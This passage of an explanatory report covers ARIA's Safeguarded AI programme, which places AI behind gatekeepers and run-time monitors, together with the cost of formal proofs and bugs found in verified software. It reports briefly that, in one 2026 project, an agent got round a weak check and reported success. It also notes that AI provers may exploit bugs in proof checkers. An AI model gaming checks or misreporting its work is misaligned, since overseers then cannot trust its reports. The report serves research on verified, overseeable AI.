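Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would lead to an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Rival countries could check each other's certificates without trusting each other. He estimated that they might agree to this if it could make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime. These figures come from a simplified game-theory model, so they are weak evidence about what governments would do.

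### Balancing an electricity grid

One use Dalrymple proposed was balancing an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment. In the simplified example below, an AI controls a fleet of batteries and electric-car chargers. The numbers are illustrative.

The world model starts with physics. The grid's generators turn in step, which gives the current a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second). If a power station fails and supply falls L gigawatts short, the generators slow down and the frequency drops at about

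50L/(2E) hertz per second,

where E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds. Suppose E is 200 and the largest power station supplies 1.2 gigawatts. If that station fails, the frequency falls by 0.15 hertz every second. The world model also contains two probabilities for the next hour: at most 5 in 100,000 that a second station fails, and at most 3 in 100,000 that the batteries deliver less power than they report.

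The specification is that the chance of the frequency falling below 49.5 hertz in the next hour must be less than 1 in 10,000.

The AI now proposes a schedule for the hour, with a certificate. The certificate shows that, for any demand the world model allows, the schedule keeps the frequency at 49.8 hertz or above and holds 1.2 gigawatts of battery power in reserve. If one station fails, the batteries replace its output within a second, so the frequency falls no lower than 49.65 hertz. The schedule can therefore violate the specification only if a second station fails or the batteries supply too little power. The chance of either is at most 8 in 100,000, which is below the limit. The checker confirms each step, and the gatekeeper lets the schedule take effect.

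While the schedule runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the world model. If the two disagree, or if the AI proposes a change to the schedule that the verifier can't approve in time, a backup controller takes over, as in run-time assurance. The backup has to keep the grid running, perhaps at greater cost, because switching everything off would cause a blackout. Approving one hour at a time makes the proof easier because it has a shorter period to cover.

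Small errors in the world model can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of error is one in a million each second, the confidence over an hour is about 99.64%. The chance of failure could then be 36 times the limit, even with a perfect proof.

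People are harder to model than generators, and a driver may unplug a car at any moment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a range of behaviour and proving that the specification holds across that range, so that nobody has to predict what a particular person will do. But if the range lets every driver unplug at once, the reserve disappears and the specification can't be proved. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to rule out, just as obstacles appearing directly in front of the driverless train had to be ruled out in the proof about it.

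### The programme as planned

Dalrymple organised the programme around three doubts: that anyone can specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet such a specification would be competitive, and that anybody would use it. DARPA had left its transition studies to the last phase of HACMS, but ARIA looked for users early. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from August, offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects. ARIA planned to give two to four teams over £8 million more in a second phase. Its most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using safeguarded AI in daily work by 2028.

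The call excluded projects to verify ordinary software. ARIA said that AI researchers already considered such verification possible and valuable, whereas its mission was to change what people thought possible. It also noted that software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, because the specification implies the world model.

In April 2025 ARIA invited proposals to develop the AI itself. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop AI models that would help write world models, verify plans and train controllers. The winner would need excellent security, because AI that reliably meets any specification could also meet a harmful one. ARIA warned that it might not fund any applicant.

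### What the pilot teams delivered

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA chose nine teams for the first phase. One of them, SAGEflex, worked on a harder version of the grid problem. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid over the next decade, too many for a central system to direct. According to the Power System Architecture Laboratory's *ARIA SAGEflex*, many AI agents could learn to coordinate these devices, but grid operators will not adopt this method without safety guarantees. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* gives three aims: a graded set of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing the agents, and a list of what the gatekeeper would need to do.

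Public results from the pilots are scarce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes the results of one team, SAILS, which studied the supply of medicines. SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

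This is roughly what ARIA had asked for. The pilots were supposed to produce requirements, test problems, data and a plausible route to deployment, and the second phase would produce the working system. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper works. There is no public record of a gatekeeper controlling a grid or a supply chain, even in a trial.

### Two cancellations

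ARIA announced in November 2025 that it had stopped the £18 million competition. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for. When he told colleagues they would probably choose no winner, ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs.

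ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of applications, although it let the pilots finish and considered extending a few. According to ARIA, the projects were originally meant to demonstrate a safer way of selling access to powerful AI, in which customers would receive a verified solution to a particular problem instead of chatting freely with the model. The plan assumed that developers might keep the riskiest models from the public. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption false, and that it could do more good by strengthening its tools and applying them to cybersecurity.

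Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 version of the thesis, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with software. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

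Kathleen Fisher, who had managed HACMS at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive during these changes. Her experience may have made cybersecurity more attractive, but Dalrymple had already said in the November interview, before she took up the post, that he wanted to demonstrate the tools on a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

### Verified software and a red team

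The new direction has £20 million in funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published in May, seeks three to six "blue teams" to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a red team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue teams then study the results and choose their next target. In HACMS the red team attacked at the end of each 18-month phase, so ARIA's teams should find their mistakes much sooner.

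ARIA expects a blue team to have only two to four people but to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which shows how much of the proof work it hopes to give to AI. It wants a red team because a specification may be incomplete or overlook a real method of attack. The proofs will cover only attacks that exploit the behaviour of code, not those that trick an employee into revealing a password or exploit a badly configured system. ARIA estimates that the attacks within its scope account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

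The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and all must end by November 2027. By early December 2026 ARIA had not announced who won the first round, though some teams may already be at work. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA says it will name the winners "in the coming months" and invites more blue teams to apply, but gives no date for the next review. A team that starts in February 2027 would have time for about five cycles.

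Work on the mathematics behind the tools is further along. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven had closed. Together they are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

### Adaptation or retreat?

ARIA's explanation is convincing for the £18 million competition. Commercial models have since become much better at formal proof, and a new non-profit would have struggled to keep up. Stopping a project because someone else will soon do the work is good management, and few public agencies do it so quickly.

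The explanation is weaker for the applications. Better AI should also make it easier to model a grid and verify its controller, so rapid progress alone is not a reason to give up the applications. Dalrymple gave two better reasons in the November interview: AI is already helping attackers, and software projects produce results faster than physical ones. Even so, ARIA moved to work that it had rejected in 2024 on the grounds that people already believed it was possible. The move also avoids the problem that has held back most autonomous vehicle projects, because verifying a firewall doesn't require a model of drivers or the weather.

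The guarantee also covers something different now. Under the original plan, ARIA would have proved limits on what an AI system did while running. A verified firewall may contain no AI, even if AI wrote the code and the proof. Such a firewall could protect the public from attackers who use AI, but it would not show that an AI can safely be put in charge of a power station.

The programme still reflects ARIA's original ideas. Dalrymple and colleagues included verified software for cyber defence among their examples of guaranteed safe AI in 2024, and the theory projects still cover physical systems and neural networks. The change also makes it more likely that somebody will use a product of the programme before it ends. But two of Dalrymple's three doubts, whether verified AI can compete and whether anyone would adopt it, remain untested for physical systems. Ammann has raised the possibility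 of another call for applications in 2027, but any team it funded would have less than a year before the programme ends to do work originally scheduled for about 18 months.

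## What proofs cost and how far they scale

ARIA is counting on AI to do much of the proving in its new security projects. Until recently, people had to write strong proofs by hand, which often took longer than writing the program. AI has cut this labour drastically, but proof has other limits too, so the savings are much larger for some kinds of system than for others.

### Counting the work on seL4

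Fisher and colleagues collected figures for eight verified systems:

| System | Size in lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, an operating-system kernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 |
| CompCert, a C compiler | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 |
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 of code and proof | Under 5 |
| CertiKOS, a hypervisor, which runs other operating systems | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
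| SHA-256/HMAC, code for authenticating messages | 407 of code, 14,400 of proof | Not given |
| RockSalt, a checker for untrusted browser code | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 |
| Nucleus, a memory manager | 6,000 of code and proof | 0.75 |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 of code and proof | 0.5 |

Published figures for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they cover different work. The 13 in the table are two for designing and writing the kernel and 11 for proving it correct. The developers spent another nine on verification tools. Adding these to the 11 gives the 20 person-years of proof effort cited in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, counts 25 for the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the final proof did not use. He attributes about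 12 of these to the kernel proof.

The size of the proof also depends on when it was measured. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, reports in *Proof Statistics* that the first complete proof in 2009 had 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 lines of C. By 2015, added features and further proofs had brought the total to about 500,000 lines. The table therefore seems to combine the effort of the first proof with the size of a later one. The 2009 figures give about 27 lines of proof per line of C, not 48.

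Klein puts the cost at about $700 per line of code for the whole project, under $350 for the kernel proof alone, and about $230 if the same team did it again. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) give $362 per line for the correctness proof and $78 for the security proofs in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*. Some of them worked for General Dynamics, which planned to use seL4 in its products. Both papers compare these costs with $1,000 per line for conventional software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, which they say provides weaker assurance.

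That comparison favors seL4, because the $1,000 covers design, testing and certification as well as verification. Klein acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair. The $1,000 figure may also come from a single company's estimate. Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, attributes it to the kernel maker Green Hills in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). Heiser's comparison with Pistachio, an unverified kernel that researchers wrote in similar circumstances, is more useful. Pistachio cost a third to a half as much per line as seL4.

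### Why some proofs take more work

CompCert took three person-years, less than seL4, although the two are about equally ready for practical use. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is partly because a compiler has a shorter specification than a kernel, since the compiled program must do what the source program does.

The second is modularity. CompCert translates a program in more than ten passes, so its developer, Xavier Leroy, could prove each pass correct separately. In a kernel, many operations use the same records, and each operation has to preserve every invariant about them. With 100 operations and 50 invariants, there are 5,000 statements to prove, and doubling both numbers raises the total to 20,000.

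This agrees with Heiser's observation that effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. By that rule, a kernel ten times as large as seL4 would take about 1,300 person-years, compared with 130 for ten unconnected programs of seL4's size. The rule is too rough for planning, but it explains why Klein thought full proofs of programs millions of lines long were infeasible, and why he expected applications to be easier to verify than kernels of the same size.

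Writing the code and the proof together also helps. Fisher and colleagues explain that anyone verifying an existing program must first work out from its text and documentation what it is supposed to do. Developers who know they will need a proof can avoid writing code that is hard to reason about.

Heiser's group took this further with a programming language called Cogent. Its compiler translates a program into C and generates a proof that the C matches the original, so people only have to prove that the original meets its specification. The group tried this on two functions of a file system and spent 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Cogent accounts for only part of the difference, because the file system was more modular than a kernel and the two functions totaled just 500 lines.

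### Proving it again after a change

Potts and colleagues argue that proof makes a program cheaper to change. After a change, engineers can rerun the proof, and the proof assistant immediately shows which steps no longer work. Conventional certification requires repeating expensive reviews and tests.

This saves the work of finding what a change has broken, but someone still has to repair the proof. Potts and colleagues give no figures for how much work repairs take. They can take a lot, as the original proof did, because a new operation may need a different invariant, which every existing operation must then preserve. Between 2009 and 2015 the seL4 proofs grew by about 300,000 lines, more than the length of the first proof, though some of those lines prove new security properties.

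A proof can also go out of date even if the program doesn't change. The CH-47F team used seL4 on a processor that seL4's proofs did not yet cover, and the Autoware researchers had to start again when their proof tool changed. A vehicle may be in service for decades, so its maker would have to pay to update the proofs long after they were first completed.

### Labour, states and cases

Three barriers limit the size of a proof, and only one is plainly the amount of labour required. Labour was the barrier for VIPER, since more people could have finished its proof. The Line 14 project avoided most of this labour by using an automatic prover.

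The second barrier is the number of states that a model checker has to explore. If two processors each carry out ten steps, and the steps can interleave in any order, there are 184,756 possible orders. With three processors, there are about 5.6 trillion. Hiring more people does not reduce this search unless they find a way to avoid it.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that runs on several processors at once, using a logic that tracks which part of the system owns each piece of memory. While one processor owns a record, no other can change it, so the proof can follow that processor alone and ignore most of the possible orders in which the processors' steps could occur. This avoids an enormous search through those orders, but somebody has to write a long proof instead.

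The third barrier is the number of cases a verifier may have to check in a neural network. Reluplex and its successors reduce that number, but large networks are still hard to check. A proof about a kernel can build on its designers' reasons for believing it would work, whereas a network's weights come from training, so there is usually no such reasoning to write down. More labour helps here mainly if it produces a better algorithm.

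### AI-written proofs

Early tests of AI on seL4 gave modest results. GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected theorems. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a much smaller model, which companies could run on their own computers, proved 52% of a different set of 660. They had trained it on other seL4 proofs and gave it the relevant definitions and lemmas for each theorem, so it was filling gaps in an existing proof rather than planning a new one.

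Larger models can now solve almost all the tasks in some benchmarks. DafnyBench, published in 2025, contains 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Breen, Letson and colleagues verified 725 of them in *AxDafny* (2026), 6.5 percentage points more than the best previous result. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) covers proofs about real software in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks, close to the benchmark's maximum, for $118 to $135 depending on the tools and settings, or little more than a dollar per proof.

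Whole programs are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a proof checker, on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent fully solved 27 projects, but ten were not fully solved by any agent. Many of the failures involved invariants that spanned several modules. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of proving shared lemmas first.

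AI agents had mixed results when they wrote code and proof together. On easier projects, they could choose a simpler program that met the same specification, but on harder ones they rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. These results suggest that modular programs are easier for AI to verify too, though they date from August 2026 and newer models may do better.

### A kernel in 102 days

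The verification of xv6 is the clearest evidence of how much labour AI can save in verifying real software. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, slightly fewer than the part of seL4 verified in 2009. Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT completed the proof with AI agents in 102 days, including the time spent building their verification framework. If both worked full-time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's proof and tools.

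The two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once, the start-up code and the compiled program, all of which seL4's first proof left out or assumed to be correct. The xv6 proof does not show that the kernel will ever respond to a command, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. seL4's later proofs do rule out such leaks, except through timing. xv6 is used mainly for teaching and does not have to meet the performance demands of a commercial kernel.

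The agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel. Nobody had to read the proof, because Rocq checked every step. The researchers still planned the proof in detail and designed many of the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The project also weakens two older lessons about how much work proofs take. Although xv6's developers had not designed it for verification, the researchers proved it correct with few changes apart from fixing 11 bugs. They have since moved the whole proof from Rocq to Lean, a bigger change than the Autoware researchers' tool upgrade.

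Other projects also show falling costs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software whose AI-written code and annotations produced 49,280 proof obligations, more than the Roissy shuttle had, and an automatic prover settled all of them. Some defects survived because nobody had specified the properties they violated, and an agent got round a weak check and reported success. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of 62 cents per program for writing specifications and verifying code against them. It contrasts this with five months of manual work on one program that reads security certificates, but the benchmark programs in its average may be much simpler.

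AI can remove most of the labour of writing models for model checking, but the computer still has to explore the states, so AI helps less when that search is the bottleneck. Writing such models can take experts months. *Specula* (2026) reports on AI-written models of 48 systems, with a median cost of $57 and a median time of 3.7 hours. The two longest runs were for modules that needed far larger searches than the others.

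### Two enormous theorems

The largest AI-written proofs are in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but rewriting it so that a computer could check every step was expected to take years. One mathematician had a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how AI agents did the rewriting in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.

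Martin and colleagues then repeated the proof with a newer model and no researcher directing the work (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). In October, Axiom Math finished an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

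| Project | People and agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first proof | One researcher, dozens of agents | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat, repeated | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |
| Finite simple groups | Company staff, dozens of agents | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The second Fermat proof was faster partly because the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions these used, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They produced about two billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. At the price of $40 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

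Axiom's project needed more people. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, including four core contributors. Even if all 31 worked every day for 24 days, the total would be only about two person-years, though this may leave out preparation.

### From mathematics to vehicles

Much of this carries over to vehicle software. A proof assistant checks a proof about brakes the same way it checks one about prime numbers, so engineers don't have to read millions of lines either. The methods for organising agents should carry over too. In the first attempts at Fermat's theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which and kept each proof in a separate file. Contracts like those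 in AGREE could divide an aircraft's software in a similar way.

But the agents working on Fermat's theorem had a published proof to follow. New software has no such proof, and some of the statements engineers want to prove about it will be false until they fix the code. seL4's developers, for example, found 144 bugs during verification. The difference is one of degree, since Axiom's team also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments. Vehicle software also keeps changing, unlike a theorem.

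The biggest difference between a proof of Fermat's theorem and a proof about a vehicle is the subject matter. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic could check automatically that its version matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The proof assumes only the standard axioms of mathematics. A theorem about a vehicle also needs assumptions about brakes, sensors and other traffic, and no library has the right versions of those to check against.

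Proofs that took less work would have helped HACMS more than Assured Autonomy. AI agents could probably have verified much of the tool that generated the Little Bird's connecting code, or updated seL4's proofs for the CH-47F's processor. They could have done little for TaxiNet's vision network, because there was no formal specification to verify it against.

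## Writing the specification and modelling the world

The lack of a formal specification, which held back work on TaxiNet, affects many other autonomous systems. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research from 2007 to 2018 and found that the two main difficulties from outside the robot are modelling its surroundings and giving regulators and the public enough evidence to trust it.

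### Six properties in order of difficulty

The table lists six properties that people might want to prove, starting with the easiest to specify.

| Property | Who could write the specification | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One program cannot touch another's memory | The kernel's designers | Proof from a model of the processor, plus attempts to break out |
| Two trains never share a block | Railway engineers, using the operator's track map | Proof, plus tests of the track data |
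| Two aircraft never collide | An aviation standards committee | Proof for stated manoeuvres, simulation for the rest |
| A car keeps a safe following distance | Regulators and car makers, once they agree on braking rates | Proof of the formula, plus measurements of brakes and sensors |
| A network sees the centreline | Nobody yet, though people can label example images | Tests on new images, or comparison with GPS |
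| A system causes no harm | No single profession, because it depends on law and ethics | No complete check, only partial limits and records of actual harm |

The later properties in this order are harder to specify because they involve more of the outside world. The order has little to do with how hard the proofs are. seL4's developers spent 11 person-years verifying a kernel that isolates memory, while the proof of the following-distance rule takes a few paragraphs.

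Memory isolation concerns only the inside of a computer, and the processor's manufacturer publishes how the processor should behave. A metro operator controls the track and the trains. In the air, another pilot may do almost anything. Bak and Tran avoided modelling this by assuming that the other aircraft flies straight. On the road, the safe gap between the same two cars can be 4 metres or 111 metres, depending on the assumed braking rates and reaction time.

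The last two properties are difficult in a different way, because people can recognise a centreline but not define it formally, and they may not even agree on whether a particular case counts as harm. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that people expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that "reasonable" is very hard to turn into requirements for a machine.

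Expressing safety as a number does not solve this. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers could check this directly only by putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. They therefore have to derive separate requirements for the sensors, the planning software and the brakes, and show that a car meeting all of them would stay below the accident limit.

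### Three assumptions that autonomous vehicles break

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions behind most proofs about moving machines:

- The controller knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, such as the position of every obstacle, at least to within a known error.
- The designer knows everything that the vehicle and the other agents around it might do in each situation.
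- The designer has equations of motion accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions.

One example is a car approaching a stop sign, which follows the same rule as the driverless train. The rule takes the sign's position as a number, but a real car has to find the sign in a camera image, and it has no number to use if a branch hides the sign. Unlike the sign, a pedestrian can move, so if the car must also avoid one, the designer has to state everything the pedestrian might do.

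The third assumption matters because the rule is derived from the equations of motion, so errors in them can make the rule wrong. Suppose the train in the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second. Its rule allows it to accelerate when the obstacle is 231 metres away. If wet leaves reduce its braking rate from 1 metre per second squared to 0.8, it could need 283 metres to stop, about 50 metres more than it has.

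A robotaxi meets none of the three assumptions, whereas a metro nearly meets them all. Fulton and colleagues tried to reduce the first problem with FOSSIL, a program that finds known objects in an image by comparing it with stored pictures and then allows only actions that satisfy a formal safety rule. They tested it on the video game *Road Runner*, where objects are much easier to recognise than on a street, and FOSSIL does not guarantee that it recognises them correctly. A later version learned the effects of its own actions and produced better rules than those based on the designers' assumptions, but the researchers called these experiments exploratory.

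Like Mobileye's researchers, they argued that relying on statistics alone would take an unrealistic amount of driving. But Waymo's record has since weakened that argument for injury crashes.

### Bugs in verified software

Mistaken assumptions also cause faults in ordinary software, where researchers can count them. For example, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the random tests that exposed faults in the verified compiler CompCert. Each test program had only one correct result. The researchers compiled it with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years, they reported bugs in 11 compilers.

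In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code, checked whether faults in one system also occurred in the others, and disrupted the network and disks. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disks, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

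More recent tests cover AI-written code. Lean (2026), which develops the Lean proof assistant, describes in a June presentation how an AI rewrote the compression library zlib and proved the new version correct. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer then had another AI attack the new version, and it found two bugs in 105 million test runs. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined two cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs and reported 13 vulnerabilities.

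| Verified software | Faults in unproved code or tools | Faults in specifications, models or proofs |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, excluding crashes | 6 | 2 |
| Three distributed systems | 14 | 2 |
| AI-written compression program | 2 | 0 |
| Two cryptographic libraries | 9 | 4 |

In the first three rows, the testers found no proved code that violated its specification. Fonseca and colleagues spent over eight months looking for errors in the proved protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, and found none. A sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 such errors. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that proof works well on the code it covers. The remaining faults fall into three groups.

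### When the specification omits something

One of the distributed systems, IronFleet, lets many servers act as a single reliable one. A network may deliver the same request twice. If the request is to add one to a counter, the server should add one only once. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server would carry out both copies of a request, and the altered program still passed verification.

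IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the property they set out to prove did not include this requirement. They added a code comment clarifying this. A programmer who read only that the system was "verified" could still have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

The compression program has a similar gap. Its main theorem is that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem is useful, but users also need evidence that the output is smaller and that other programs can read it.

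A specification can also require the wrong thing. Kobeissi found four faults in CE Labs' specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, quotes CE Labs as saying in February that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, lists the four faults as counterexamples. The company disputes how serious the problem is, but in its reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan agreed that developers should explain exactly what they have verified and against which specification, and said the company was rewriting its documentation to do so.

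### When the model of the environment is wrong

A server's environment includes the network. Chapar, another of the distributed systems, used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose one user replaces an old message with a question and a second user answers it. If the network then delivers the old message again, it can overwrite the question. A third user then sees the answer but not the question, which the system was supposed to prevent.

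Chapar's developers could have avoided this, since the network's behaviour is well documented. Nobody has comparable documentation for a city street. Leahy and colleagues call the missing parts "unknown unknowns", which a designer cannot model because nobody has thought of them. A monitor can detect some of these errors as the vehicle drives, for example when its brakes have become weaker than the model assumes. But somebody still has to specify whether the vehicle should then brake earlier, avoid hills or stop.

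### When other software or hardware behaves unexpectedly

Six of the eight faults found in CompCert were in the part that first reads the C program, which the proof did not cover. The other two came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model lacked this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that was too large. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

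Proofs may also omit limits on memory. In Verdi, the third distributed system, a server more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the lead server by trying to catch up. The code that crashed came directly from the verified program, but the proof did not cover memory use.

One bug was in the software that runs all Lean programs, where a specially made 156-byte file given to the compression program could cause a memory error. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that this software works. The other bug was in the part of the compression program that opens archive files, for which nobody had written a specification.

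Proof tools can fail too. One of IronFleet's tools reported success even if the prover had crashed, because it stopped reading the prover's output too early. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described a more serious bug in Lean itself. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bug does not show that Anthropic's much longer proof is wrong.

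Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq. They think CompCert's developers are very unlikely to have exploited one by accident. This is less reassuring when AI writes the proofs, because an agent may try thousands of arguments and keep whichever one the checker accepts. One defence is to check the proof with multiple independently written checkers, and Lean lists several.

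### The cost of finding out what to prove

Few projects have measured how much work it takes to establish requirements. Fisher and colleagues mention this work as a reason not to verify existing software, but give no figure for it.

The best estimate comes from the labour figures for the Roissy shuttle, which imply that analysing the requirements took about 18% of the total labour, compared with about 25% for proof. If AI had done all the proving, requirements would have taken about 24% of the remaining labour. The shuttle is a train that runs on its own track, and its customer had already written down the requirements.

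### How to check an AI-written specification

AI can also help to write specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". If a user asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the right output could be [1, 2, 3, 4], or [1, 3, 4] if the user wants to drop every number that appears more than once. A formal specification settles which output is right, but if AI writes the specification, only the user can say whether it matches what they wanted.

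Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, proposes testing whether a specification accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. Both tests use an example with a known answer. The specification should accept that answer and reject an altered version of it.

This method caught a mistake in a specification that GPT-4 had written for a program to find the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepted the correct answer, 2, 3, but it also accepted an empty list, which has no elements that could break either rule. The corrected version also requires every common element to appear in the result.

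Developers can use the test before they write any code, but it requires good examples and realistic wrong answers. For a car, somebody would have to come up with traffic situations, including rare ones that nobody has seen yet, and the correct response to each.

If the program already exists, developers can plant faults in it and see whether verification catches them. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. It rediscovered the IronFleet omission, but needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function they targeted.

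Another method is to ask the user about the cases that matter most. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which outputs are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it shows that people can correct a specification without reading formal logic.

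AI writes specifications best when it has a precise document to translate. In the 3DGen project, AI agents turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications, and another tool used these to generate verified programs that read the data. Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions, and that it is unclear what a specification would mean for a machine-learning system.

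### What partial specifications can find

Engineers can benefit from formal specification without describing everything they want. Fisher and colleagues argue that formal methods reveal strange combinations of events early enough for designers to decide what should happen. The Collins team, for example, had no complete specification of good flying for its collision-avoidance network, but it could state that the aircraft should turn away from a dangerously close intruder. Before the team relied on the network in flight, a verification tool showed that the network did not do this when the intruder was oncoming.

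AI can produce partial specifications like this in large numbers. In a test Lahiri reports, AI-written conditions on program outputs caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs from large Java projects, including some missed by an older tool that infers such conditions from program runs. Because the AI-written conditions missed most of the bugs, passing them would be weak evidence that a program is correct. Similarly, the ACAS Xu networks passed many checks but could still cause collisions.

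## Who pays for proof and who requires it

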